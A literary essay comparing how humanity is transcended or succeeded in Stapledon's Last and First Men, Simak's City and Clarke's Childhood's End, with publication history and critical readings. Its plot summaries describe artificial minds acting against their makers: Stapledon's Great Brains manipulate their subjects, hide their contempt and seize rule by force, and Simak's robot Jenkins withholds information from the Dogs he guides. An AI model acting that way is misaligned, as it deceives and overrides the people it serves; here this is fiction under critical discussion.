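# Humanity's transcendence in Simak's City, Stapledon's Last and First Men and Clarke's Childhood's End

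## What are the three books, and how are they connected?

*Last and First Men* (1930) by Olaf Stapledon, *City* (1952) by Clifford D. Simak and *Childhood's End* (1953) by Arthur C. Clarke are works of science fiction in which other minds replace humanity. Humanity disappears mostly by turning into something else or leaving the Earth to others, though disasters also happen in these futures.

The first of those outcomes is usually called transcendence, which means passing beyond the human condition into a form of life or mind that ordinary humans cannot fully understand. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Transcendence*, writers in the genre generally agree that transcended beings and their affairs are beyond comprehension, and the entry lists *Childhood's End* among the classic treatments. This is a problem for novelists, who have to describe a state that their human readers supposedly cannot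 grasp.

A successor is a being or species that takes humanity's place, whether it descends from humans, owes its existence to them or has no connection with them. Canavan (2016) uses the phrase "sapient successor species" when discussing *City* in *After Humanity*. The beings who transcend need not be humanity's successors. In *City*, people transcend on Jupiter, while dogs succeed them on Earth.

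### The authors and the plots

Stapledon (1886–1950) was an English philosopher with a doctorate from Liverpool. He drove ambulances in the First World War and came to fiction in his forties. Last and First Men is a history of eighteen human species, with hardly any characters. The First Men, our own species, ruin themselves through war, build a world state, lose it, and nearly die out. Millions of years later the Second Men arise and fight off invaders from Mars. The Third Men build the Great Brains, enormous artificial brains that count as the Fourth Men and design the Fifth. When the Moon threatens to fall on the Earth, the Fifth Men move to Venus, and their descendants later flee a swelling Sun to Neptune. There the eighteenth species, the Last Men, can join in a racial mind, a single awareness of the whole species, but a stellar catastrophe eventually condemns them too.

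Simak (1904–1988) came from rural Wisconsin and worked as a newspaperman in Minneapolis until 1976, writing science fiction on the side. *City* follows one family, the Websters, and their robot Jenkins. Cheap flight, atomic power and soilless farming lead people to leave the cities for country estates. Jerome Webster, a surgeon, has grown so afraid of leaving home that he lets the Martian thinker Juwain die. Juwain's philosophy, which lets a person sense another's viewpoint from within, is lost for a time. A later Webster gives dogs speech. On Jupiter, a man named Fowler and his old dog Towser are changed into Lopers, the native life form, and find a paradise there. Most of humanity eventually follows. The Dogs (Simak's capital) build a peaceful civilisation of animals on Earth, using robots to do the work of hands, and come to call any human a "webster". Meanwhile, ants that a mutant once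 started toward industry for his own amusement begin to cover the planet with a single building.

Clarke (1917–2008), an Englishman who taught radar in the Royal Air Force and proposed communications satellites in 1945, is now best known for *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In *Childhood's End*, huge ships appear over the world's cities. Their crews, the Overlords, end war and poverty but refuse to let anyone see them for fifty years, because they look like devils. People settle into comfortable and rather idle lives. Jan Rodricks, a young man curious about his rulers, stows away to their home planet. While he is gone, one couple's children begin to dream of other worlds and show strange powers, and soon all young children are changing too. The Overlords then admit that they serve the Overmind, a cosmic mind that absorbs species ready for it but that they can never join. The parents' generation dies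 out. Jan returns as the last man and describes what he sees as the children merge with the Overmind and the Earth dissolves.

### Publication

Stapledon wrote his book as a book. Clarke's began as a magazine story, "Guardian Angel" (*Famous Fantastic Mysteries*, April 1950), which he expanded greatly for the 1953 novel and revised in 1990. *City* has a more tangled history, because it is a fix-up, a novel assembled from stories that first appeared separately, with linking matter added. The entry on *City* in an online history of its first publisher, Gnome Press, lists the originals:

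| Story | Magazine | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "City" | *Astounding Science Fiction* | May 1944 |
| "Huddling Place" | *Astounding Science Fiction* | July 1944 |
| "Census" | *Astounding Science Fiction* | September 1944 |
| "Desertion" | *Astounding Science Fiction* | November 1944 |
| "Paradise" | *Astounding Science Fiction* | June 1946 |
| "Hobbies" | *Astounding Science Fiction* | November 1946 |
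| "Aesop" | *Astounding Science Fiction* | December 1947 |
| "The Trouble with Ants" (in the book, "The Simple Way") | *Fantastic Adventures* | January 1951 |

John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding* and did more than anyone to shape American science fiction in those years, turned down the last of the eight stories. Reference works sometimes say that all eight appeared in the magazine, and so does the introduction to an interview with Simak by Truesdale and McGuire (1975), *Classic Clifford D. Simak Interview*. Campbell had also at first refused "Desertion", which Simak sent him in July 1943. Sýkora (2021), in *Post-dog tales about human extinction*, suggests that Campbell disliked stories in which people willingly give up being human, but offers this as a hypothesis to check against the letters. Simak himself recalled that Campbell thought the magazine had run enough of the series. Campbell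 did eventually print "Desertion", and then "Paradise", in which the whole species begins to give up being human, so it is hard to believe that the theme alone put him off.

Gnome Press published the *City* stories in May 1952 and called them a novel on the jacket, because novels sold better than collections. Simak added an "Editor's Preface" and a note before each tale, which make the book more than a collection. They also changed what the stories were about, because the magazine versions had no Dog scholars looking back on them.

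Twenty-one years later, Simak added a ninth story, "Epilog", for an anthology in Campbell's memory. He told Truesdale and McGuire that he had been very reluctant to write it because he considered the sequence finished. He reread all of *City* to recover its tone, found the writing crude and "absolutely ached" to redo it, but decided that he would lose its spirit if he did. "Epilog" first appeared in the book in a 1981 Ace paperback (1980, according to Coats (2019), in *City*). Only some later editions include it.

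### Who is speaking

The preface to *City* presents the tales as stories that Dogs tell their pups around the fire. The pups ask what a city is, what a war is, and "What is Man?", and nobody can answer them. The notes are by Dog scholars, many of whom think Man is a myth. Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell* points out that the scholars assume Dogs invented robots, since robots suit Dogs so perfectly, and dismiss space travel because everyone knows that the stars are only lights hanging in the sky. These mistakes are funny but perhaps also uncomfortable, because human scholars reason about their own origins in much the same way, and the reader belongs to the species whose existence is in doubt.

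The speaker in the introduction to Stapledon's *Last and First Men* is one of the Last Men, who has taken control of the "docile but scarcely adequate brain" of an Englishman in the age of Einstein. The Englishman believes he is writing fiction. The speaker courteously addresses his readers as members of the First Human Species and tells them that they live almost at the peak of their kind, with the decline already visible. To him, all of recorded history is a moment when the human spirit stirred in its sleep. Stapledon admitted in the preface that he could have dropped the future narrator without changing much of the plot, but he kept him because he thought nothing milder would convey his conviction that "our whole present mentality is but a confused and halting first experiment".

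Clarke uses an unnamed third-person narrator who has no part in the story, as is usual in popular novels. The narration moves between human characters and occasionally follows an Overlord. For most of the book it doesn't reveal what the Overlords want, so the reader has to guess along with everyone on Earth. A reader of *City* knows more than its scholars do, and Stapledon's narrator treats the reader as a slow pupil. The reader of *Childhood's End* is in the same position as the people in the story, which may be why the loss of the children is so much more affecting than an extinction such as that of the Sixth Men.

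Both English authors also issued disclaimers in their own voices. Stapledon insisted that he was writing "an essay in myth", not prophecy, and hoped that the wars in his early chapters would never come. Clarke opened his novel with a notice that its opinions "are not those of the author". The Seventy Year Itch, a blog by a historian of science fiction, takes that notice at face value and calls *Childhood's End* Clarke's most celebrated and least characteristic novel.

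### How much time passes

*Childhood's End* covers more than 130 years. The Overlords hide for fifty years, and about eighty years pass on Earth during Jan's voyage at close to the speed of light. The change itself happens within one generation, so the parents see it.

*City* begins around 1990, which was the near future when the book was written. By "Aesop", the seventh tale, Jenkins is 7,000 years old, and the eighth is set later still. Each human character sees only a small part of this history, but Jenkins sees nearly all of it and gives the book whatever continuity it has.

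Stapledon's book covers two billion years, far more than the other two, and he knew that readers would not feel the length of that span. He included five diagrams, each covering a much longer period than the one before. The first runs from 2000 BC to AD 4000. On the fifth, as Clarke remembered it, the formation of the planets and the end of man lie an eighth of an inch apart. The prose has to speed up too. In the Penguin edition, our own species and its long aftermath fill more than a third of the pages, while the chapter that follows nine later species through hundreds of millions of years on Neptune takes eleven pages. The narrator warns that the rush of events is an illusion of the telling, and that most of those ages were quiet or stagnant.

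### Who had read whom

Clarke repeatedly acknowledged his debt to Stapledon, most fully in *Last and first man of vision* (Times Higher Education, 1995), his review of Robert Crossley's biography of Stapledon. In it, Clarke describes finding *Last and First Men* in 1931 in the public library at Minehead, where he was born. Before returning the book, he summarized its whole future history and copied all five time scales. "No other book had a greater influence on my life," he writes, quoting his own words from the biography's jacket. In 1948 he persuaded Stapledon to lecture to the British Interplanetary Society, a club for space travel enthusiasts. Clarke opened the discussion after the lecture, which was the only time they met.

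An essay of 1983, which the page *Arthur’s Favourites* quotes, moves the discovery to 1930 but agrees about its effect: the book changed his "whole outlook on the universe" and influenced much of his later writing. (He turned thirteen in the middle of December 1930, so a boy of that age, as the page has him, more probably found it in 1931.)

These statements do not tie *Childhood's End* in particular to Stapledon, but critics have. Leslie Fiedler argued that Clarke's novel made explicit the mythical meanings half hidden in *Odd John*, Stapledon's 1935 story of a superhuman boy. When Clarke came across this claim in 1995, he was flattered and said he had had "absolutely no idea". The Seventy Year Itch instead links the novel to *Star Maker* (1937), where a Cosmical Mind stands at the end of evolution much as the Overmind does. The likeness is close and Clarke knew *Star Maker* well, so he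 probably drew on it, though this is inferred from the books and not from anything he said about writing *Childhood's End*.

There is no comparable testimony from Simak about Stapledon. In a 1953 speech to Minneapolis librarians, he recalled starting with Jules Verne and "graduating from him to Haggard and Wells", then traced the genre from the legend of Icarus through Plato, Thomas More and Swift to Poe. The speech is transcribed in full on Science Fiction Ruminations, a blog on older science fiction. He did not mention Stapledon, whose future history was by then more than twenty years old, either there or in his 1975 interview with Truesdale and McGuire. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 4* (2024) summarises a 1971 video interview in which he named Haggard, Wells and Poe as his early reading. He gave the same three names in 1980, adding "and the rest of them", in the conversation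 reproduced as One Reed's *Interview with Clifford D. Simak* (2011).

This silence proves little, because the known interviews all date from 1971 or later, when nobody was asking Simak about books he might have read in the 1930s, and "the rest of them" could include many authors. When he explained where *City* came from, he pointed to the Second World War. Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs* quotes him as saying he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing".

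By coincidence, Stapledon's *Sirius*, a novel about a dog with artificially heightened intelligence, came out in 1944, the same year the first talking dog of *City* appeared in "Census". Simak and Stapledon hardly had time to borrow from each other. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf*, Stapledon did not at first know that genre science fiction existed, and was startled when someone showed him the magazines.

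Simak's "Desertion", in which a man and his dog will not come back from a better form of life, preceded Clarke's *Childhood's End* by nine years. Clarke could easily have seen the series, since he was selling to the same editor. *The Cosmic Loneliness of Arthur C. Clarke* (Clareson, 1976) dates his story "Rescue Party" to the May 1946 issue of *Astounding*, one issue before Simak's "Paradise". But the dates establish only that Clarke had the opportunity, and no known remark of his connects *Childhood's End* with Simak.

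## How do people stop being human, and who chooses it?

Simak wrote "Desertion" before any other story in the *City* series, according to Adventures Fantastic's *Retro Hugos*, and it can be read on its own. Humans have built domes on Jupiter, where the pressure outside is fifteen thousand pounds per square inch and corrosive rain never stops. The domes are so hard to maintain that the survey wants people who can live outdoors. The survey has a converter, a machine that can turn a human into one of the native Lopers and back.

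Kent Fowler, who runs Dome No. 3, has sent out four men in pairs, and none has come back. He sends a fifth, Harold Allen, who also vanishes. Buhlert, in *Retro Review*, highlights Miss Stanley, the converter's operator, who accuses Fowler of sending young men to their deaths from a safe office so that he can be the man who opened Jupiter to settlement. Buhlert connects this quarrel to the war, since generals were doing much the same in 1944. Fowler suspects that the converter is faulty, but Miss Stanley insists that it works, and the biologists stand by their data on the Lopers. Her accusation has stung him, so he decides to go next. He takes his old dog Towser because he would feel bad leaving him behind.

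Outside, the gale Fowler saw from the dome feels like a breeze, the ammonia rain is gentle and the air smells of lavender. When he tries to call Towser, he finds himself speaking in thought, and the dog answers. Towser says he always talked to Fowler, who never understood. They race to a waterfall of ammonia that pours over a cliff of frozen oxygen, and begin to know things nobody taught them, including how to make metal that stands up better to the Jovian atmosphere, which would have been very useful to the survey. Fowler also senses "mysteries beyond the pale of human thought", and he now understands that the missing men preferred to stay. Towser won't go back because the people in the dome would turn him into a dog again, and Fowler replies that they would turn him "back into a man".

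Butler (2020), in *Beyond Humankind*, calls this a moment of transcendence. It is one, although nobody in the story chooses it beforehand. Five men go out on a mission, Fowler goes to find out what happened to them, and Towser goes because his master takes him. They choose to stay Lopers only when they already have the minds of Lopers.

### "Paradise" and Webster's dilemma

After five years on Jupiter, Fowler becomes human again and returns to Earth to tell everyone what he has found, but he can't put it into words. Joe, a mutant genius with no interest in humanity's future, has completed Juwain's unfinished philosophy for fun, and he explains it to Tyler Webster, the chairman of the World Committee. The philosophy could carry humanity forward "a hundred thousand years in two generations". It would also let people understand what Jupiter was like for Fowler.

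Webster sees where this leads. His reasoning, as Sýkora reconstructs the scene, comes to something like this:

1. People who really understand what Fowler experienced will want to go to Jupiter.
2. The Juwain philosophy will let them understand it.
3. Those who go will take up "a life other than the human life", so if nearly everyone goes, the human race ends, and its ideals and dreams end too.
4. The only way to keep Fowler's message from them is to kill him.
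5. Nobody has killed another person for 125 years, and killing is wrong even to save the race.

Tyler Webster lets him live because he cannot bring himself to commit murder. He arguably fails humanity by doing this, as an earlier Webster, Jerome, did when he could not bring himself to leave his house.

Sýkora takes the scene as a victory of deontology over utilitarianism, in which a rule against killing prevails over a calculation of the best outcome. But the calculation may not favour killing Fowler. A utilitarian who counted only happiness would let him speak, because Lopers are happier than anyone on Earth and nobody dies in becoming one. To justify the murder, Webster would have to believe that the human way of life should continue even if everyone would be better off without it.

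The fourth premise is also weak. Five other men are already Lopers, and any of them could come back as Fowler did. Anyone else could repeat the experiment, so killing Fowler might have delayed the exodus by only a few years.

### Evolution and design in Stapledon

In *Last and First Men*, populations, not individuals, change from one species to another. This happens over generations, either by evolution or because one species designs the next.

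Stapledon shows how little anyone controls the first process. Millions of years after the disaster that nearly wiped out the First Men, the survivors' descendants have diverged. One line has become the Second Men, who are massive, live for about 190 years, see two extra primary colours and love their neighbours without effort. Another, descended from a ship's crew that sailed from Siberia, has shrunk into stooped creatures resembling baboons, some of which are kept as cattle by a clever species of monkey.

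The Third Men are the first to try to remake human nature deliberately, and they argue about how to do it. The orthodox party wants to improve the human body and mind without adding anything essentially new. Others want to breed mediums who can talk to the dead. A third party wants to breed for intelligence alone and leave every other bodily function to machinery. Most of the rulers and most of the public reject this last plan, but a few rulers go ahead in secret. Centuries of religious war follow before the two sides settle in different regions. The experimenters then use selective breeding and alter germ cells, fertilised eggs and growing bodies until they have made the first of the Great Brains.

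### New bodies for Neptune

The nearest parallel to the Lopers comes much later, on Venus. The Eighth Men, a species of engineers, are planning to breed people for Mercury because they expect the Sun to shrink. Then their astronomers discover that a cloud of gas will collide with the Sun and make it swell enormously. Neptune is the most likely refuge, but the Eighth Men can't live there. They can barely support their own weight, and the air pressure is so great that they dare leave their ships only briefly, in steel diving suits.

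Some of the Eighth Men propose to spend their remaining time on pleasure, but almost all finally agree to use it to produce a human being who can carry "the torch of mentality" to Neptune. They alter Neptune's atmosphere, warm one region by annihilating matter, plant specially designed vegetation and settle the Ninth Men there. Then they return to Venus and die a few centuries later, when the blazing cloud on its way into the Sun catches the planet.

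The Jupiter survey copies an animal that already thrives on Jupiter, and the new bodies are so good that nobody comes back to report. The Eighth Men, by contrast, work in a hurry, know little about Neptune and produce a small copy of themselves, the Ninth Men. Stapledon's narrator thinks they should have made a tough, fertile brute, barely worth calling human, and left the rest to evolution. The Ninth Men have cramped brains and fragile bodies. Earthquakes, lava and wind wreck their buildings, the foul air makes them miserable, and they gradually lose first civilisation and then human consciousness.

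Their descendants go down on all fours and evolve into grazers, predators, seals and tiny flying mammals. In hard times some of the grazers still gather to howl in response to a leader, and some predators stop hunting in spring to sit alone on high ground, watching, until hunger drives them off. About three hundred million years after the solar collision, hounds drive a rabbit-like species into thick scrub, where it learns to dig, climb and weave nests. Its descendants, the Tenth Men, have grown new fingers from their knuckles, with traces of the old human fingers curled up inside the palm. The narrator counts them as human, but one could as easily call them a new animal with human ancestors.

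Evolution eventually produces the Fifteenth Men, who design the Sixteenth to replace themselves. The Sixteenth Men get stuck on three problems: the nature of time, how mind relates to the world, and how to fight for life while admiring the fate that destroys it. They conclude that a single brain can go no further, and they spend a hundred million years creating a species whose minds can fuse. These Seventeenth Men have flaws their makers could not have understood, and they soon design an improved version, the Last Men.

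### The racial mind

Each of the Last Men belongs to a group of ninety-six people of many sub-sexes. Their brains contain organs that are useless alone but together form a single electromagnetic system. When the group mind wakes, each member perceives the world from all ninety-six bodies and understands things that none of them could grasp alone. Meanwhile they carry on with their work, and even hold intelligent conversations, in what the narrator calls "a profound absent-mindedness".

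In the racial mind, the same thing happens to the whole species, a million million people. Each person sees the entire surface of the planet at once and experiences the species' past as a personal memory. This is rare, and the first time it lasted only one orbit of Neptune's moon. Afterwards people become individuals again and return to their gardens, jobs and love affairs, unable to remember clearly what they understood.

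Samuelson's (1973) essay *Childhood's End*, named after Clarke's novel, connects the children's transformation to the "Stapledonian fantasy of a group-mind". The two are similar, but Clarke's children, unlike Stapledon's humans, never return from the group mind.

### The children in *Childhood's End*

George and Jean Greggson live with their son Jeffrey and their baby daughter Jennifer in New Athens, an island colony of artists. The Overlords are interested in the colony because some of the most gifted children live there. The Overlords also learned from a séance at a party years earlier that Jean has psychic abilities. Jeffrey starts to dream of other planets. George takes his worries to Rashaverak, one of the Overlords, and says there must be a rational explanation. Rashaverak agrees, but he can't stop what is happening, and he advises George to enjoy his children while he has them. Jennifer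 soon overtakes her brother. She can move things without touching them, and before long she no longer needs her parents.

The change spreads from the Greggson children to the rest of their generation and leaves the adults untouched. Karellen, who leads the Overlords on Earth, compares this to crystals growing around the first nucleus in a saturated solution. He tells the parents that their children will become a single being, that they will never be able to communicate with it, and that they will be right not to think of it as human. The Overlords then take the children away to live apart. The children lose their individual personalities, move together in a long dance with empty faces, and test their powers on the world around them. At the end they turn the Earth into energy for their departure and join the Overmind.

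In *Childhood's End*, nobody asks the children whether they want to change. Their parents cannot refuse for them, and adults cannot choose to join them. Huntington (1974), in *The Unity of Childhood's End*, describes the change as something humanity receives "by grace, not by man's own works". People can show that they are ready, but a higher being has to bring about the change. Clarke writes that even the Overlords serve the Overmind "because they had no choice".

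Karellen justifies the intervention by saying that the Overlords came to prevent humanity from destroying itself, and to stop research into psychic powers that might have made humans a danger to other minds. If that is true, leaving humanity alone would have been reckless. But Samuelson points out that the Overlords keep changing their story. They first present themselves as rescuers, later reveal that the Overmind sent them to oversee the transformation, and then admit that they are also studying it for their own purposes. They don't fully understand the Overmind either. The parents therefore have to take the explanation on trust from the beings carrying out the plan, and they hear it too late to object.

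### Was the choice in *City* an informed one?

Of the three books, only *City* lets ordinary people decide whether to give up their own humanity. They decide one at a time, and nobody decides that the species should end. Each departure makes almost no difference to the human race, but it leaves the people who remain with fewer neighbours and perhaps less reason to stay.

The people who choose Jupiter in *City* are very well informed in one respect, because the Juwain philosophy lets them sense what Jupiter was like for Fowler. Someone considering an operation usually has only a description of life afterwards. Fowler is also a better witness in "Paradise", where he is human again and still recommends Jupiter, than at the end of "Desertion", where he was judging human life with a Loper's mind.

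Even so, Fowler is only one witness, and an enthusiastic one. Joe says that the philosophy "won't necessarily make you agree" with another person, but also that "you have to accept the validity" of their ideas. It is hard to see how both can be entirely true. People who can't help accepting Fowler's joy as valid may find it harder to decide that Jupiter is not for them. I think Joe's motive matters less than the order of events, because he could be playing a prank and still be telling the truth.

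## Who is left behind, and who inherits?

Not everyone in *City* goes to Jupiter. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simak, Clifford D* describes "all humans" as abandoning the Earth, but also mentions a few who stay behind in Geneva in suspended animation. Ewald's *Hobbies*, part of a critical study of Simak's fiction, reports that five thousand people still live there a thousand years later. A few others live wild in the woods. Simak needs these people because without humans nearby, the Dogs would have nobody to learn killing from.

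### The Dogs and Jenkins

The speaking dogs begin as an experiment in "Census", where Bruce Webster operates on dogs to give them speech and better eyesight. He tells a visiting census taker, Richard Grant, that he wants a different kind of mind, "one that will work with the human mind" and perhaps reach philosophies that people could not. He does not seem to consider that the dogs might one day have the planet to themselves.

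Grant has also come to ask Joe, the mutant, to help the human race. Joe is unmoved. "Race preservation is a myth," he says, arguing that the race ends whenever somebody dies. He has been amusing himself with an anthill. He put a dome over it to keep the ants warm through the winter so that they wouldn't have to start again each spring, and they already have tiny carts and chimneys. One day he breaks the dome and kicks the hill apart.

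By "Hobbies", the people of Geneva have no government, commerce or religion, and hardly any families. They fill their time with pastimes. Jon Webster is writing a history of the city, without much hope for it or for himself. His former wife, Sara, decides to take the Sleep, a form of suspended animation, hoping to wake in a better age. Their son Tom lives off the land in the woods.

Webster visits the old family house, where Jenkins, now two thousand years old, is delighted to have a Webster to serve again. The dogs, who use robots as hands, have developed abilities of their own. One of them, Ebenezer, cures Webster's warts. They also listen for Cobblies, frightening creatures from another dimension. Robots that have gone wild are building machines for some purpose of their own, and the mutants keep to their castles. Jenkins hopes for a civilisation in which all animals are brothers, but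 thinks the dogs and robots need human leadership to build it.

Webster decides that the dogs should not have human leadership, because he thinks their new way of life "must not be tainted by the stale breath of man's thinking". He returns to Geneva, seals the city off from the world, and takes the Sleep himself, intending never to wake. The dogs now have their chance, but they still have Jenkins, a human-built robot who has served one human family for two thousand years.

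Some people were outside when Geneva closed. In "Aesop", thousands of years later, their descendants, the websters, live as one more kind of animal in the Dogs' brotherhood, where wolves and bears no longer hunt. Then a young webster named Peter makes a bow and arrow without being taught and kills a robin. Jenkins concludes that humans will always reinvent weapons, however gently the Dogs and robots raise them. According to EBSCO's *City by Clifford D. Simak*, Jenkins takes these remaining humans to another dimension.

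### The ants

Joe's ants survived the kick. Ewald's *The Simple Way* dates Simak's story of the same name to about the year 13,500. In the story, the ants have put up a building as large as a township, and it is still growing. They plant tiny flea-like devices on the animals to draw the animals' robots away to work on the building. Homer, the leader of the Dogs, learns the ants' history from Andrew, a wild robot who is ten thousand years old and remembers Joe.

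The Dogs are already short of room. They have learned to travel to alternate worlds, and hold a lottery to decide who will move. Jenkins comes back from the world where he took the websters and goes to Geneva for advice on the ants. He wakes Jon Webster, who suggests the simple solution of poisoning them.

The Dogs have no chemistry, and they have not killed even a flea for five thousand years. Jenkins might have found a way to make the poison, but he keeps Webster's advice to himself, and the Dogs leave the Earth to the ants. Ewald admires the Dogs for moving away and giving up their property, because in his reading humans know only one way to deal with anyone who stands in their path. Leaving is generous, but it is easier for a people with other worlds to move to.

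The Dogs seem to be a project that a robot manages rather than free heirs. The Encyclopedia entry describes Jenkins as monitoring their "forced Evolution". John Clute, in a comment on *City* that also appears on Follow the Credits, writes that the Dogs "have been bred not to kill" and that only Jenkins remains to keep them from learning. The tales support this view. Jenkins removes the websters on his own judgement. When the Dogs need a defence against the ants, he obtains one but doesn't tell them, so they leave without knowing that they had a choice. The Dogs can hardly get full credit for refusing to kill, since nobody has offered them the means.

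Nobody planned most of what the Dogs became. Bruce Webster gave them speech, but they learned for themselves to sense Cobblies and to cross between worlds. They got their morals from those who raised them, as most people do, but their upbringing is odd because it never ends. Their civilisation is thousands of years old, and Jenkins is still deciding what they are old enough to hear. They are free in most things, but they did not freely choose the peacefulness that readers admire in them.

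The ants do not keep the Earth either. In Ewald's account of *Epilog*, Jenkins stays on at Webster House after the Dogs have gone, while the ants' building encloses the whole world except Webster Hill and five acres around it. He notices a crack in the building's wall and goes inside. The ants have all gone, leaving only huge anthills, each topped with an ornamental cast of a kicking foot. Apparently the ants thought Joe's kick was the only thing about their makers worth commemorating, or perhaps worshipping.

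In the last story of Simak's series, only Jenkins and some meadow mice are left. Then Andrew lands in a starship and invites Jenkins to the stars, where he can be useful again. The wild robots, whom nobody supervised and the Dogs largely ignored, have taken up the human project of space travel. Jenkins goes with Andrew, unable to say goodbye to the house and wishing he could weep, and leaves the Earth to the mice.

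### The Great Brains

Simak's dogs outgrow the purpose for which Bruce Webster altered them, while Stapledon's Great Brains do exactly what their makers intended, with worse results.

The party among the Third Men that wanted a super-brain argued that intelligent manipulation, the work of brain and hand, distinguishes humans from other animals. Machines already outclassed the hand, so they thought only the brain was worth improving. They wanted "a man who is nothing but man". Such a being could find out the truth about immortality, a subject that obsessed the Third Men, and people could "safely surrender to him the control of all human affairs". Their opponents replied that a human being is essentially an animal with unusual gifts, and that developing one gift at the expense of the rest would produce something badly unbalanced. Stapledon's narrator suspects these opponents, who belonged to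 the governing caste, of fearing for their own authority, but he calls their arguments cogent.

The first brain to survive for any length of time was twelve feet across, and it went mad and died after four years. After four centuries of further attempts, the Third Men produced the first true member of the new species, whose brain cells grew into pigeonholes lining a concrete turret forty feet in diameter. He had an electric pump for a heart and a chemical factory for a digestive system. He took almost fifty years to reach the mental level of a bright adolescent. Ten years later, he had learned everything the Third Men could teach him and seen that much of it was foolish.

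He was driven by curiosity, had very skilful hands, and at first took no interest in the society that kept him alive. In time he began to enjoy suggesting solutions to its problems. They were so brilliant that people asked for more, and he became autocrat without seizing power. He felt nothing for his subjects, but he had worked out an accurate psychology of their behaviour and handled them as a good trainer handles animals. He despised their religion, which revered living things, but was careful never to show it.

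After about three thousand years, the first Great Brain designed others like himself because he needed equally capable colleagues for his research. About ten thousand Great Brains came to live on mountains, under the sea and deep in the planet, communicating by a kind of radio telepathy. The Third Men, who had once been their sponsors, gradually became their farmhands and mechanics.

After another three thousand years of research, the Great Brains reached a standstill. They knew almost everything in one sense, yet felt they understood nothing. They had no legs or friends, so they couldn't go for a walk or see a friend as a human scholar might. They grew jealous of their servants' love affairs and freedom of movement, though they would not admit it to themselves, and began to treat them unfairly. Then they announced a vast new programme of research. The servants would work harder, all useless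 animals would die, and the Third Men would have to stop breeding new creatures, which was both their art and their worship.

Most of the Third Men rebelled. The Great Brains were vulnerable because they depended on electric cables and deliveries of food, and some of them starved. But the Brains had secretly bred a race of Third Men whose wills they could control from a distance, and they used this army to kill the rest, including the servants who had stayed loyal. The Brains kept a few specimens in cages.

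Victory got the Great Brains no closer to the truth. They spent thousands of years experimenting on the captives, with great cruelty, looking for a better design of brain tissue, but did not find one. They did notice that the captives valued one another, their art and the activity of their bodies with the same clear conviction that the Brains felt about knowledge. The Brains had always put such tastes down to stupidity. Now they realized that they were missing something themselves, and that more brain would not supply it, because the lack came from having so little body and so little of the lower brain.

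The Brains in *Last and First Men* cared above all for knowledge but could not rebuild themselves thoroughly enough to reach it. They decided to make a being better equipped to do so and enjoy its achievement at second hand. They designed the Fifth Men, giants more than twice our height who live for three thousand years and feel the full range of emotions but can control them all. The narrator compares this feat to a blind race inventing eyes after studying physics. The Brains chose not to make the Fifth Men immortal, in case a species meant only as a stage mistook itself for the goal.

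In *Last and First Men*, the Great Brains failed to understand the Fifth Men once they became independent, and tried to rule them. In the war that followed, the Fifth Men destroyed the Brains by starvation and explosives, but lost much of their own population and all of their civilisation, which they had to rebuild. In *City*, by contrast, Jon Webster, though far less intelligent than any Great Brain, judged his own kind unfit to guide its successors and so locked himself away.

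### The Last Men

The Last Men on Neptune have no successor waiting. They had expected a very long future, in which they would steer their planet closer to the cooling Sun and perhaps eventually settle the galaxy. Then a nearby star turns violet and begins to burn itself up, and its radiation infects other stars. The Sun will burn up too, and within about thirty thousand years nothing will be able to live near it. Neptune cannot move away fast enough to escape.

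Stapledon's Last Men are shaken at first, though they do not show it. Gradually they learn to see human history as a finished work of art, and they would be content to spend their remaining time on their culture and on exploring the minds of the past. But after one of the rare awakenings of the racial mind, they find they have taken on another duty, to scatter the seeds of a new humanity among the stars.

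The Last Men plan to build artificial particles, something like protons and electrons, that are light enough for the Sun's radiation to drive them across the galaxy. In favourable conditions the particles should combine into spores, which would grow into simple organisms with a built-in tendency to evolve toward intelligence. The Last Men know that few, if any, of these seeds will land anywhere suitable. Any intelligent beings that do evolve will know nothing of the eighteen human species, because the seeds carry no memories.

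The Last Men find this work almost unbearable. They are philosophers and artists by temperament, so well reconciled to fate that they have trouble wanting to resist it. They seek the necessary stubbornness by studying how earlier and cruder people, including us, kept fighting for lost causes. This explains the narrator's remark at the start of the book that his people need our help.

In the epilogue of *Last and First Men*, set twenty thousand years later, the Sun has begun to break down and tumours have killed most of the Last Men. The racial mind is gone, telepathy is failing, and people who had forgotten selfishness now envy and sometimes murder one another. Of several hundred stations for launching the seed, fewer than twenty have ever worked. The narrator can no longer remember why extinction once seemed beautiful to him, and asks what beauty there can be in being "roasted alive like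 a trapped mouse".

They carry on anyway. The narrator admits that there may be no rational defence of the project except that they chose it when they were wiser, and he is not sure that they were wiser then. Those who still can form a Brotherhood of the Condemned to comfort the others until the sowing is finished. The youngest of the Last Men, whom the radiation has damaged least, speaks the final words of the book, among them "It is very good to have been man."

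### The Overlords and the last man

In *Childhood's End*, the adults have no such task to keep them going. No more children will be born after the last ones leave, so people have no reason to plan for anything. Some kill themselves, and others look for death in dangerous amusements. The colonists of New Athens had founded their island to keep art alive in a world grown too comfortable, although Samuelson observes that they never believed their creations had much real value. They decide to die together and set off an atomic bomb beneath the island. George and Jean Greggson, whose son and daughter were the first to change, wait for the explosion side by side.

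Jan Rodricks misses all this. He left Earth inside a model whale that the Overlords had ordered for a museum on their home planet, and he returns to Earth only a little older to find every other human being dead. The Overlords let him live near the base where they study the children from a safe distance. He is now the finest pianist in the world, according to Clarke's narrator, and he plays for hours a day.

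When the children start to interfere with the rotation of the Moon, the Overlords judge it too dangerous to stay. They offer to take Jan with them, but he prefers to remain and tell them by radio what he sees, which is the last useful thing a human can do. He describes without fear a burning column rising from the planet, and then the ground turning transparent. The children burn the Earth as fuel, so no later species can take it over, as one species after another does in *City* and *Last and First Men*.

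Jan's report goes to the Overlords, who need it badly. They live long, orderly lives and know far more science than humans ever did, but they lack the powers of mind, such as intuition and telepathy, that a species needs to join the Overmind. Samuelson writes that they envy species that can join. Clarke calls their position an "evolutionary cul-de-sac". They have served as midwives to the same change in other species, yet they still have only a theory that the Overmind is trying to grow. They keep collecting evidence, presumably in the hope of finding a way out.

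The Overlords are in a similar position to Stapledon's Great Brains, who also reached the limit of what intelligence could do for them and found that they lacked something it could not provide. The Great Brains could at least design another species that had it, whereas the Overlords can only help bring it about in species they did not choose.

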